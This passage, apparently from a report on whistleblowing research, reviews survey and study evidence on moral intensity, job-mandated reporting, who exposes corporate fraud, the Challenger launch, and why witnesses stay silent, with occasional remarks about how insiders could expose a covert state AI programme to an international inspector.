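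This matters because the Board concluded from the survey that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. Even if the 2.5 per cent figure is right, slightly more people called protection from reprisal very important (59.3 per cent) than correcting the wrong (57.4 per cent). The two look about equally important, and danger to life is well ahead of both on either measure.

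The ranking may also partly reflect respondents giving answers that sound good. Few civil servants would say in a government survey that other people's lives don't matter to them, or that they would report wrongdoing for the money. Respondents could rate everything as very important, so they never had to choose between saving strangers and keeping their jobs. Nicholls and colleagues list ten studies in which money made people more willing to report, which suggests that some people underestimate how much it influences them. Very few respondents had recently seen a danger to life at work, so the survey is weak evidence that people who put lives first on a questionnaire would do so in practice.

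### Why grave wrongs can stay hidden

In theory, graver wrongs get reported more because they are harder to overlook and stopping them does more good, while the witness stands to lose no more by reporting them. Keeping quiet about a grave wrong should also weigh more heavily on the conscience. Khan and colleagues found some support for this last point. Employees who thought a wrong was more serious expected to regret keeping quiet about it, and this expected regret helped explain why they were more willing to report.

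The weak point is the assumption that reporting a serious wrong is no riskier than reporting a minor one. A junior employee can steal stationery without help, but falsifying a company's accounts for years usually takes somebody senior. If the most serious wrongs tend to have powerful people behind them, witnesses with more reason to report also have more reason to fear retaliation.

The Board asked people in its survey how likely they would be to blow the whistle on various kinds of wrongdoer, which gives some idea of how much the wrongdoer's position matters.

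| Wrongdoer | Very or somewhat likely to report |
|---|---|
| Own supervisor | 62% |
| A higher-level supervisor | 63% |
| A co-worker in the same group | 68% |
| A political appointee in the agency | 68% |
| A federal employee outside the group | 73% |
| A contractor or vendor | 79% |

People seem most reluctant to report those who have direct power over their working lives. Rank alone can't explain this pattern, because people were readier to report a political appointee than a supervisor, even though the appointee usually ranks higher. Nicholls and colleagues found five studies of the wrongdoer's status, and in all five people were less willing to report a superior. A study they cite on a related question points the other way, since people were more willing to report wrongdoing when the organisation relied heavily on the project concerned. The 17-point gap between supervisors and contractors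 is modest, though it may well be wider among real witnesses, who have real supervisors to fear.

Witnesses can also play down a grave wrong by telling themselves that everyone does it, that the figures are probably wrong or that somebody more senior must have approved it. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of applying standards they normally hold. There is little direct evidence that it keeps witnesses quiet. Nicholls and colleagues found one study that linked it to weaker intentions to report. Khan and colleagues found that "rationalisation" altered the effect of seriousness on intentions, but they use the word for a witness's reasoning about the harm and the threats, not for making excuses.

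Rationalisation is a bigger problem for the surveys. People who said nothing have reason to remember the wrong as minor, and people who reported it and suffered have reason to remember it as terrible. Felt seriousness would then correlate with reporting even if it played no part in the decision to report. Estimates of cost and frequency are somewhat less vulnerable, because it is harder to misremember a $200,000 contract as a trivial sum than to decide that the wrong wasn't so bad.

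### A small chance of a catastrophe

Jones's theory is hardest to apply to a wrong that will probably do no harm but could do an enormous amount. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company forged the test results for the seals on an underground store of toxic waste. She thinks the store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. A leak would happen in about forty years, reach the water supply of 20 million people and kill 100,000 of them. The expected number of deaths is therefore 100.

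In a nearby factory, a fitter sees his foreman remove the safety guard from a press. Without the guard, the press has a 50% chance this month of killing the colleague who operates it, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5. By expected deaths, the forged tests are 200 times worse.

*Moral Intensity Dimension Ratings Across Clinical Vignettes*, a table from a study of trainee clinicians, scores twelve clinical cases from 1 to 5 on each component of moral intensity, for a total out of 30. Here is a rough attempt to score the waste store and the press the same way.

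| Component | Forged seal tests | Missing guard |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | 5 | 2 |
| Social consensus | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of effect | 1 | 4 |
| Temporal immediacy | 1 | 5 |
| Proximity | 1 | 5 |
| Concentration of effect | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 26 |

Nearly everyone disapproves of forgery, but people disagree about how much a remote risk to a later generation matters, so the forged tests get 3 for social consensus. Their total of 12 is less than half the missing guard's and below the lowest score among the twelve clinical cases, which was 20. A witness who responds to all six components equally would find the forged tests much easier to ignore.

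That prediction depends heavily on the scoring. One death and 100,000 deaths are only three points apart on a five-point scale. Adding the scores also gives proximity as much weight as magnitude, although the evidence for proximity is much weaker in the review by Kusyk and Schwartz. If only magnitude and social consensus count, the forged tests score 8 out of 10 and the missing guard scores 7, which reverses the prediction.

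Real witnesses presumably differ in this way. Some respond mainly to harm that is near, likely and soon, and the forged tests would hardly trouble them. Others multiply the size of the harm by its probability and would be appalled. Witnesses may also disagree about the probability. An engineer who puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 10 expects 10,000 deaths, while a colleague who has read the same file and puts it at 1 in a million expects 0.1. Social consensus varies too, depending on whether a witness judges what is normal by the project team or by outside specialists.

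The theory therefore predicts that a harm like this will greatly alarm a few people and leave many unmoved. Average concern would be a poor guide to whether the secret gets out, because an inspector may need only one good report.

The alarmed engineer would still have trouble proving a 1 in 1,000 risk. She would do much better to report the forgery, which has already happened and which almost everyone agrees is wrong. She can prove it by producing the original test results. A clear rule in an AI agreement could similarly let a witness report a breach without having to show that it was dangerous.

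## When reporting is part of the job

Role-prescribed reporting is reporting that the witness's job or profession requires. A clerk who comes across a forged invoice may wonder whether it is any of her business, but an internal auditor has little reason to wonder, because the company pays him to look for forged invoices. Most surveys find, as one would expect, that people with such a duty report more often. But the best-known study of large corporate frauds found that people with no duty to look for fraud exposed most of the cases.

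### Where the duty comes from

Internal auditors and compliance officers have a duty to report wrongdoing as part of their job. The duty ends when the job does, and they normally report to somebody inside the organisation, such as a senior manager or a board committee.

A professional code still applies when a member changes employers. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if they are overruled in a way that endangers life or property. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, requires them to act if they think patients are at risk. The council can end the career of a doctor who ignores this rule, whereas the engineers' society can do little more than expel a member. Since 2017, the international ethics code for accountants has allowed them to break confidentiality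 in some cases to report lawbreaking to an authority.

Some reporting rules apply to everyone in an organisation. Since 1989, US federal employees have had a duty to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption to the appropriate authorities. The duty doesn't guarantee a report, since about a third of witnesses in the 2010 federal survey told nobody even though it was in force. It applies to some two million people, so it doesn't single anyone out. Company rules that require staff to report one another may do better. *On the effectiveness of peer reporting policies* found that the link between how obliged people felt to report colleagues and how often they did so depended on whether their employer had such a policy and how strong it was.

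### Whether a routine report counts

Near and Miceli's 1985 definition includes reports that the job requires, but Jubb's excludes them. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (Al-Thani and Wright, 2026) quotes another definition, which requires the disclosure to be voluntary. The choice of definition can greatly change how much whistleblowing a survey finds.

The Australian survey with the 39 per cent reporting rate is a good example. In *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, Brown, Mazurski and Olsen (2008) report that 2,146 of 7,663 public employees, or 28 per cent, had formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they had seen in the past two years. Of these reports, 669 concerned personnel and workplace grievances, which Brown and colleagues don't count as whistleblowing, leaving 1,477 people, or 19 per cent of employees. After also accounting for people's roles in the organisation,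 they estimate that only about 12 per cent of employees, or roughly 920 people, were whistleblowers. If role explains most of the remaining drop, over a third of the reports about matters of public interest came from people doing their jobs.

An estimate of how much wrongdoing comes to light should include people whose job involves reporting it. Their behaviour is less useful for predicting what an ordinary engineer or clerk would do.

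American courts have sometimes given reports made on duty less protection than voluntary ones. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo in 2000 arguing that a sheriff's deputy had misstated facts to obtain a search warrant. He said his superiors then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover what public employees say as part of their official duties. A prosecutor who took the same complaint to a newspaper might have had a stronger claim. In 2001, a federal appeals court had interpreted the whistleblower statute in a similar way. Congress overturned that 2001 ruling in 2012, although federal employees whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing still have to meet a stricter test.

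The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, pays rewards for tips about fraud but generally excludes internal auditors and compliance staff. Companies already pay these people to find wrongdoing, and a reward might tempt them to save what they find for the regulator. CPA Academy's *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors* notes that audit and compliance professionals occasionally qualify. For example, an auditor may qualify if 120 days have passed since she reported the matter internally, which gives the company about four months to deal with it before she has a financial reason to go to the SEC.

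### Whether people with a duty report more

The classic study of role-prescribed reporting, *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?* (Miceli, Near and Schwenk, 1991), found that a sense of duty matters even among people with the same job. It surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who had seen what they considered wrongdoing. Those who did not feel compelled to report it, either morally or by their role, were less likely to do so, as were those who rated their own job performance as below average and those in highly bureaucratic organisations.

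Some heads of internal audit saw wrongdoing but did not feel that their role required them to report it, perhaps because it fell outside the year's audit plan or because they thought it was another department's problem. The study can't show whether auditors report more than other employees, since it included only auditors. It also has the usual timing problem, because the auditors described their sense of duty after they had reported or kept quiet.

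Miceli and colleagues also found that auditors were more likely to report to an outside agency, instead of to someone in the organisation, if the wrong harmed the public or co-workers, if few other people had seen it, or if the organisation was highly regulated. The same was true of theft by relatively low-level workers. Calling the police about a warehouse thief is very different from reporting the chief executive to a regulator, and a verifier would mostly need the second kind of report.

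In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, Vadera, Aguilera and Caza reviewed the research up to 2009 and found that seeing reporting as part of one's role was among the few personal factors consistently associated with reporting. Results for personal morality were mixed. Their main evidence is a 2002 analysis by Miceli and Near of three groups: the federal employees of 1980, a sample of internal auditors, and 1,952 women in the federal executive branch who had experienced sexual harassment. Witnesses who saw reporting as part of their role were more likely to report and to think their report had worked.

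Some of the other evidence in the review is weaker than it looks. Vadera and colleagues include studies of Israeli soldiers and South Korean police officers, but these measured whether people thought that others important to them wanted them to report, which is closer to social pressure than to a job duty. They also say that research on fast-food workers linked duty to actual reporting. In that study, workers with a stronger sense of duty were more inclined to report a colleague who stole. Actual reporting was correlated with that inclination and with views about how fairly the restaurant punished people, so any effect of duty on behaviour was probably indirect.

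Experiments on a duty to report have had mixed results. *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (Trevino and Victor, 1992) tested whether making reporting part of everyone's role would make people more inclined to report a peer. Participants read about misconduct in two invented settings, and the results differed between them. Belonging to a profession doesn't reliably increase reporting either. *Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service* (Fieger and Rice, 2018) identified several occupational and professional groups that reported less than expected.

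### Who exposed large corporate frauds

If duty were the main reason wrongdoing came to light, auditors and regulators should expose most frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tested this on American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They removed foreign and smaller companies, cases that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million and a few other groups, which left 216 frauds. These frauds are alleged, because the companies almost always settled without admitting anything.

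For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the events that exposed the fraud. This was often not the famous whistleblower. They credit the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower. In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. The other 152 break down as follows, leaving out a few minor categories.

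| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Duty to look for wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Usually none |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | None |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | None |
| Journalists | 13% | None |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Yes, in their own field |
| Outside auditors | 10.5% | Yes, but auditors dispute how far it goes |
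| SEC | 7% | Yes |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% | None |
| Shareholders | 3% | None |

Auditors and the SEC together exposed about as many frauds as employees did. Even when industry regulators are included, people with a mandate to look for fraud exposed less than a third of the cases. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7 per cent and the journalists' rose to almost a quarter.

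This is strong evidence against relying on mandated reporters alone, but it doesn't show that a duty to report has no effect on the individual, because a large company has thousands of employees and only one audit firm. Suppose, using invented head counts, that 50 employees knew about each fraud and ten outside auditors worked on each company's accounts. Then about 26 of 7,600 informed employees (0.3 per cent) exposed a fraud, compared with 16 of 1,520 auditors (1 per cent). On these assumptions, an auditor is about three times as likely as an informed employee to expose a fraud, even though many of the auditors may have noticed nothing.

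The categories also hide some people with a duty to report. The "auditors" are outside accounting firms, so an internal auditor who persuaded the board to confess would be among the 64 cases that the study mostly sets aside. Some of the "employees" had financial jobs. James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, was an assistant treasurer. And frauds that an auditor catches early may never reach the newspapers, in which case they aren't in the sample.

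In October 2002 a new American auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of cases they exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The rise is hard to attribute to the standard alone, because much else changed at about the same time. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had just collapsed over its work for Enron, which must have frightened the others. Dyck and colleagues made a broader comparison in a 2007 draft of the paper, in which some of the shares differ. They found that people with an explicit mandate exposed 35 per cent of frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the anti-fraud law of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

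### How a duty helps

A duty to report probably helps most by making clear who is responsible for reporting. In the earlier example, where four in five witnesses got past each of four steps, 41 per cent reported. If a job description specified who was responsible and which channel to use, only two steps would remain and 64 per cent would report.

People with a duty to report also tend to have better evidence, since they can ask for documents without arousing suspicion. In the fraud study, people with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely than others to be the ones who exposed a fraud. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because outsiders investigate more thoroughly when the story or the profit is big enough.

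In the 2010 federal survey, Dungan and colleagues found that witnesses who better understood what the various watchdog agencies do were more likely to have reported, which suggests that a ready channel helps. Mandated staff can also receive reports from everyone else. In *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors*, a survey of 129 chief internal auditors at US manufacturers, 71 per cent had received complaints from whistleblowers in the previous two years, and investigators found 65 per cent of the complaints to be true.

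A duty to report should also partly protect an auditor from the charge of disloyalty, because he can say that he was only doing his job. There is less evidence for this. In both of Trevino and Victor's studies, people who thought someone who reported a peer was highly ethical also found that person unlikeable.

### Dependence on the people under scrutiny

The main weakness of making reporting part of someone's job is that the organisation they scrutinise usually pays them. According to Dyck and colleagues, half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year. Auditors who had missed or kept quiet about a fraud that someone else exposed lost the client 14 to 15 per cent of the time, and the normal rate among large companies was 5 per cent. Auditors who spoke up did not win significantly more new clients to make up for it. The figure of one half rests on only about 16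 cases, but the gap is large, and the company ended the relationship in nine out of ten of these departures.

This gives auditors a reason to take a narrow view of their duty. In 2005 the head of one of the four largest accounting firms said an audit attests to the accuracy of a company's statements, based on information the company provides. On that view, an auditor can miss a fraud and still have done the job. Firms can also reward silence. The SEC suspended an Arthur Andersen partner for improper conduct in the audit of the refuse company Waste Management, and Andersen later promoted him.

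Employers can also remove the people whose job requires them to report wrongdoing. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, in a single night. The managers of a covert AI programme would find it even easier to avoid such reports, since they could fill the safety posts with people who believe in the project or leave them empty.

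### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger was lost after engineers did their full duty to warn of the danger and managers overruled them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wrote to his superiors that a failure of the seals could kill people. Engineers at the company suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal properly.

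On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued against launching the next morning. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, and in a teleconference they advised NASA not to launch below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk in private. A senior executive then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his superior in Utah signed it. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

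The engineers knew that speaking up was their responsibility, had the best available data, and were speaking directly to both their employer and its customer, so none of the usual explanations for silence applies. But their data on cold launches were too sparse to prove the danger. Boisjoly later complained that the managers had wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when normally engineers had to prove that it was safe.

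They also had no route around the managers who had overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. An inspector who relied on safety staff inside a programme would face the same problem unless those staff could contact the inspector directly. McDonald described the teleconference to the commission at a closed hearing about two weeks after the accident.

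## Whether reporting is expected to change anything

The Thiokol engineers presumably argued so hard because they thought they could still stop the launch. Many witnesses don't have that hope. Perceived efficacy is a witness's belief that reporting a wrong would get it corrected, and futility is the absence of that belief. When researchers ask people why they kept quiet about a problem at work, they often cite futility more than any other reason, including fear of punishment. It is less clear that futility actually keeps more people quiet than fear does.

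### Three beliefs in one

Someone who expects a report to work believes that the recipient will take it seriously and has the power to act, and that the action will end the wrongdoing. Suppose a laboratory technician learns that one of her company's factories is dumping solvent in a river, but reporting it looks futile to her. Her supervisor would believe her but has no say over the factory. The director of operations could stop the dumping but might never read her email. The environmental regulator would read her report and fine the company, but if the fine is less than the cost of proper disposal, the dumping will continue.

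Each of these doubts has its own remedy, such as a prompt reply from the director or a larger fine. Staff in a covert AI programme would probably doubt mainly that anyone could make their government stop, since an international inspector would have good reason to take a well-documented tip seriously.

Surveys usually merge the three beliefs. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board came closest to separating them in 1983, when it asked witnesses who had kept quiet whether they thought nothing *would* be done or nothing *could* be done. In the 14 agencies it had also surveyed in 1980, 53 per cent chose "would" and 13 per cent chose "could", so most of the doubt was about the agency's willingness to act rather than its ability.

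The answers also depend on who would receive the report. In its 2010 survey, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees whether various bodies would take an allegation seriously and keep the source's name secret. The employees had more confidence in federal watchdogs than in Congress or the news media. The Board pointed out that civil servants may simply think well of other civil servants.

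### Reasons people give for silence

The 1983 survey is especially useful because it asked for reasons from people who had witnessed wrongdoing and told nobody. In the 14 agencies, 53 per cent said that nothing would be done and 37 per cent said that reporting was too great a risk. Across all agencies the gap was wider, at 61 against 34 per cent. Respondents could give several reasons. Only 1 per cent of those in the 14 agencies said the matter was too unimportant to report. Only 324 people answered in these agencies, so each of their figures could be off by about five points.

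Research on employee silence, which covers workplace problems of all kinds, has produced more mixed results. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time MBA students with full-time jobs. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The issue was often unequal pay or a colleague's poor performance, and only a fifth of the interviewees mentioned ethics or fairness.

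| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees | People out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% | 11 |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
| Fear of harming somebody else | 20% | 8 |

Here, one more person cited futility than punishment, and fewer people cited either than cited each of the two social fears. James Detert and colleagues similarly reported in *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (2010) that more people held back because speaking up seemed pointless than because they were afraid. Their article was also mostly about routine problems and ideas for improvement, which are much less dangerous to raise than a crime.

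The best recent figures come from England's National Health Service, which asks its staff every year whether they feel safe to speak up and whether they expect anything to happen if they do. About 751,000 people working for NHS trusts answered the latest NHS Staff Survey (2026) in autumn 2025, a response rate of 49 per cent.

| Share of staff who agreed | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 60.3% |
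| I am confident my organisation would address it | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| I am confident my organisation would address them | 59.5% | 55.5% |

All four figures for 2025 are five-year lows. Since 60.3 per cent of staff felt safe and only 47.6 per cent were confident of action, at least 12.7 per cent, or roughly 95,000 respondents, felt safe without being confident. Fear can't be what would keep them quiet, so doubt that reporting will change anything is a separate obstacle. However, the survey doesn't show how many of them had seen something wrong and said nothing, and some of those who weren't confident were only undecided.

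Some of this doubt may arise because managers made improvements without telling staff. The charity Patient Safety Learning points out that 39 per cent of staff did not agree that they get feedback on changes made after people report errors.

### Does futility outweigh fear?

The ranking of motives discussed earlier weakly supports the Board's view that employees care more about whether their agency acts than about personal consequences. The Board also relied on responses to a list of concerns that might affect a decision to report. Fifty-four per cent of respondents said that believing nothing would be done would matter to some or a great extent. No more than 41 per cent said this of any personal consequence.

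But the list split personal consequences into at least nine items, including trouble with co-workers (41 per cent), dismissal, demotion or suspension (37 per cent), a worse appraisal (36 per cent) and a lost promotion (31 per cent). An employee who feared only losing a promotion and one who feared only trouble with co-workers would be counted under different items. The share who feared at least one of the nine could be anywhere from 41 to 100 per cent, so we can't conclude from the list that futility matters more. The interviews by Milliken and colleagues have the same problem, because three of their categories are fears about what would happen to the speaker.

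An older survey avoids part of this problem by making people choose between factors. *Whistleblower Protection* (1992) reports the answers of 1,055 federal employees surveyed by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. When employees could rate every factor separately, 90 per cent said it was of great importance that something would be done, and 84 per cent said the same of protection from reprisal. GAO then asked which factor would most encourage them to report.

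| Factor | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Something would be done | 42.2% | 33.7% |
| I could remain anonymous | 32.9% | 8.3% |
| The problem was very serious | 13.5% | 22.0% |
| I would be protected from reprisal | 7.4% | 26.9% |

People mostly want anonymity because they fear what others will do to them. Together, anonymity and protection from reprisal account for 40.3 per cent of first choices, almost the same as the 42.2 per cent for action. The totals are also close when second choices are included. On this evidence, fear of reprisal and the wish for action are about equally strong motives.

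People may also prefer to cite futility because it blames the agency, whereas admitting that the risk put them off can sound cowardly. Behaviour in the early 1980s suggests that the fear was real. Between 1980 and 1983, the share of silent witnesses who cited risk rose from 20 to 37 per cent, and the share of reporters whom nobody identified as the source rose from 24 to 41 per cent. Witnesses seem to have become more frightened and coped by hiding their names, which would help explain why the reporting rate did not fall.

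Surveys of current staff also leave out people who have left. Those whom managers forced out would probably mention retaliation more than those who stayed. But some people leave because speaking up seems futile. One interviewee at an internet consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues that everybody had known about a problem and many had quit because they didn't think speaking up would make a difference. Including former staff could therefore shift the result either way.

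When a questionnaire asks whether a witness kept quiet because reporting seemed futile or because she feared retaliation, there is often no single right answer. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to weighing expected benefits against expected costs. Suppose a witness would value stopping a fraud at 100 points and thinks a report has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it. Retaliation would cost her 50 points, and she puts the chance of it at 20 per cent. The expected benefit is 5 points and the expected cost is 10, so she keeps quiet. She would report if either the chance of success rose to 15 per cent or the chance of retaliation fell to 5 per cent, so she could truthfully give either reason for her silence.

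The two beliefs also reinforce each other. If a report about a manager fails, the manager stays in charge and can punish whoever made it, so a witness who expects failure has more reason to be afraid. One of the interviewees knew that a colleague had been rebuked after complaining to the boss, and concluded that she would get nowhere and would only look bad. In the NHS figures, the share who felt safe to speak up and the share who expected action moved in the same direction every year from 2021 to 2025. A lack of power may explain both beliefs. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, See and Pan, who found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence.

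Neither belief is a reliable guide to how often people report. Among NHS staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.9 per cent in 2021 to 54.9 per cent in 2025, even though staff became less likely to feel safe or to expect action over the same period. Much of the abuse came from patients, and reporting a patient is less risky than reporting a manager, so this is only indirect evidence about whistleblowing.

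The evidence supports a more modest claim than the Board's. Expecting a report to change nothing is about as common a reason for silence as fear of punishment, and removing only one of these reasons will leave many people silent. In the example above, if the witness thought her report had no chance of success, she would have nothing to gain by making it even with complete protection, though she might still report out of duty or to clear her conscience. The most common complaint in the 1980 and 1983 surveys was that nobody would fix the problem, but Congress concentrated on fear. According to GAO, it drew on the Board's report about those surveys when it passed the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which made reprisal easier to prove.

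### Whether reports work

Near and Miceli's *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995) proposed a demanding test, under which a report is effective if the wrong stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. They thought effectiveness would depend on the whistleblower, the recipient, the wrongdoer, the wrong and the organisation, and much of their argument is about power. An engineer whom the company can't replace has a much better chance of stopping a colleague's fraud than a temporary clerk has of stopping the practice that earns most of the company's profit.

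Outsiders struggle to tell whether a wrong has stopped, let alone why, so most studies measure something easier. For its 2010 study, the Board questioned the inspectors general of 32 agencies, and 24 replied. Most said employees' disclosures were very important to their work, and many said disclosures had led to prosecutions or savings. An investigator would remember such successes, and the answers don't show what share of reports achieved anything.

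*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of internal channels. It uses records of nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 American public companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for employers. American law has required public companies to have such a system since 2002, mainly to catch accounting fraud, but 54.9 per cent of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7 per cent were about accounting.

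Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and cheaper lawsuits. These results fit better with the explanation that managers heard about problems early enough to fix them than with the explanation that more reports meant more wrongdoing. An earlier version of the study, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), linked an increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system (a typical difference between companies) to 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits over three years and settlements 20.4 per cent lower.

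This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the reports caused the improvement. A company with decent managers may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. Fewer lawsuits also may not mean less wrongdoing, because a manager who learns of a problem early can settle it quietly or hide it better. Some companies may set up a hotline mainly to please the authorities. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, notes that legislators, regulators and enforcement agencies give companies incentives to have one.

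Some evidence also suggests that reports to the government change how companies behave. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used whistleblower cases obtained from the US government. After facing allegations, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, compared with similar companies, and the change lasted at least two years. The study is closer to Near and Miceli's test because it measures the conduct itself. Some of the companies might have improved anyway, if employees tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst.

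Witnesses who expect reporting to change nothing are therefore probably too pessimistic, at least in companies that a court or regulator can punish. Pessimism would be more justified in a state's covert AI programme, where the people receiving internal complaints would be the ones keeping the programme secret.

### From internal to external channels

Near and Miceli's model predicts that some employees whose managers ignore them will report to somebody outside the organisation. The figure people most often quote in support comes from the SEC, which has said in its annual reports that about three-quarters of the award recipients who worked for the company they reported had first raised the matter internally or understood that their superiors already knew about it.

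That wording is broader than the usual summary, that three-quarters reported internally first, because it may include employees who knew that the boss was aware and reported nothing themselves. Award recipients are also unusual, because the SEC pays only when a tip helps to bring a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million.

More importantly, the figure is the share of external whistleblowers who had first reported internally. The share of people who go outside after an internal report fails could be much lower. In the 2010 federal survey, 33.4 per cent of witnesses told their immediate supervisor and no more than 6.2 per cent told one of the listed outside bodies. Even if everyone who went outside had told their supervisor first, they would be fewer than one in five of those who told a supervisor. Some supervisors must have fixed the problem, so the people who told them had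 no reason to go further. If half did, at most about 37 per cent of the people whose supervisors did not fix the problem went outside. An outside inspector should therefore expect not to hear from most people whose managers ignore them.

Employees who are willing to report misconduct still prefer some channels to others. GAO asked federal employees in this group how willing they would be to use each of several channels. Half were greatly or very greatly willing to use a government hotline, and 43 per cent to tell a supervisor or other manager, but only 21 per cent were as willing to tell a member of Congress and 12 per cent to tell the news media.

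A good internal channel may also keep problems from reaching outsiders. Stubben and Welch (2018) found no evidence that companies with more internal reports had more external ones. The effect of an external channel on internal reporting is harder to measure. The share of internal reports that concerned accounting fell after 2010, when Congress introduced rewards for reporting to the SEC. Some employees may have taken their evidence to the SEC instead, but the share would also have fallen if other kinds of report had become more common.

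## Workplace climate, loyalty and the presence of other witnesses

A company with a good hotline may still receive few reports, because employees judge partly from the people around them whether they are really supposed to use it. Ethical climate is employees' shared view of which conduct their workplace expects, rewards and punishes. Suppose a bank's written policy forbids opening accounts without the customer's consent, but the branches that open the most accounts this way win the sales prizes. New staff will soon notice that the climate differs from the policy.

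Climate also differs from leadership, meaning what managers say and do, and from how safe people feel speaking up. A branch manager may be scrupulous in a bank where almost nobody else is. A cashier who is married to the regional director may feel safe complaining even though she knows the bank doesn't reward ethical behaviour. In practice the three tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects reporting.

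### Supervisors and co-workers

In a 2013 survey of American employees, witnesses to wrongdoing who believed that top management cared about ethics reported it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent where ethics seemed a lower priority (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation*, 2015).

Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013), in *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*, asked whether a supervisor's good example is enough when co-workers don't set one too. They used a survey of 33,756 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology firms. In the past year, 6,554 of these employees had seen a breach of their company's standards, and 51 per cent of those witnesses had reported it to management or another appropriate person. Witnesses who rated their supervisor as ethical were more likely to have reported the breach (a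 correlation of 0.18), as were those who rated their co-workers as ethical (0.16).

The combination of supervisor and co-worker ratings mattered more than either rating alone. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that about two-thirds of witnesses who rated both well above average would report, compared with 40 to 45 per cent of those who rated either or both well below average.

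Like ECI's, this survey was taken only once, and an employee whose supervisor thanked her for a report will probably think better of him afterwards. It also recorded individual opinions, whereas a climate is a view that people share. A stricter test would compare whole teams whose members agree about what their workplace is like.

Mayer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reporting intentions of 197 newly hired salespeople at a food company. Their average willingness to report was 6.3 out of 7, perhaps because they were only five weeks into the job and their employer had sent them the survey.

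Mayer and colleagues tested cause and effect in an experiment with 116 people, whose average age was 20. Each participant believed they were in an online team of six competing for $300, but the experimenter controlled the other five accounts. The team's leader sent a message that stressed either doing things properly or winning. Later a teammate announced that they had looked up information on their phone, which the rules forbade, and three others either objected or cheered. When participants afterwards described the task for the experimenter, 47 per cent mentioned the cheating.

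Neither the leader's message nor the teammates' reaction made a significant difference by itself. The leader's message raised reporting only when the teammates had objected, and this result only just reached significance. The two messages also differed in instructions as well as tone. The ethical leader asked participants to share any problems after the task, while the other leader told them to take problems to their teammates, so the experiment may partly show that people report more when asked to.

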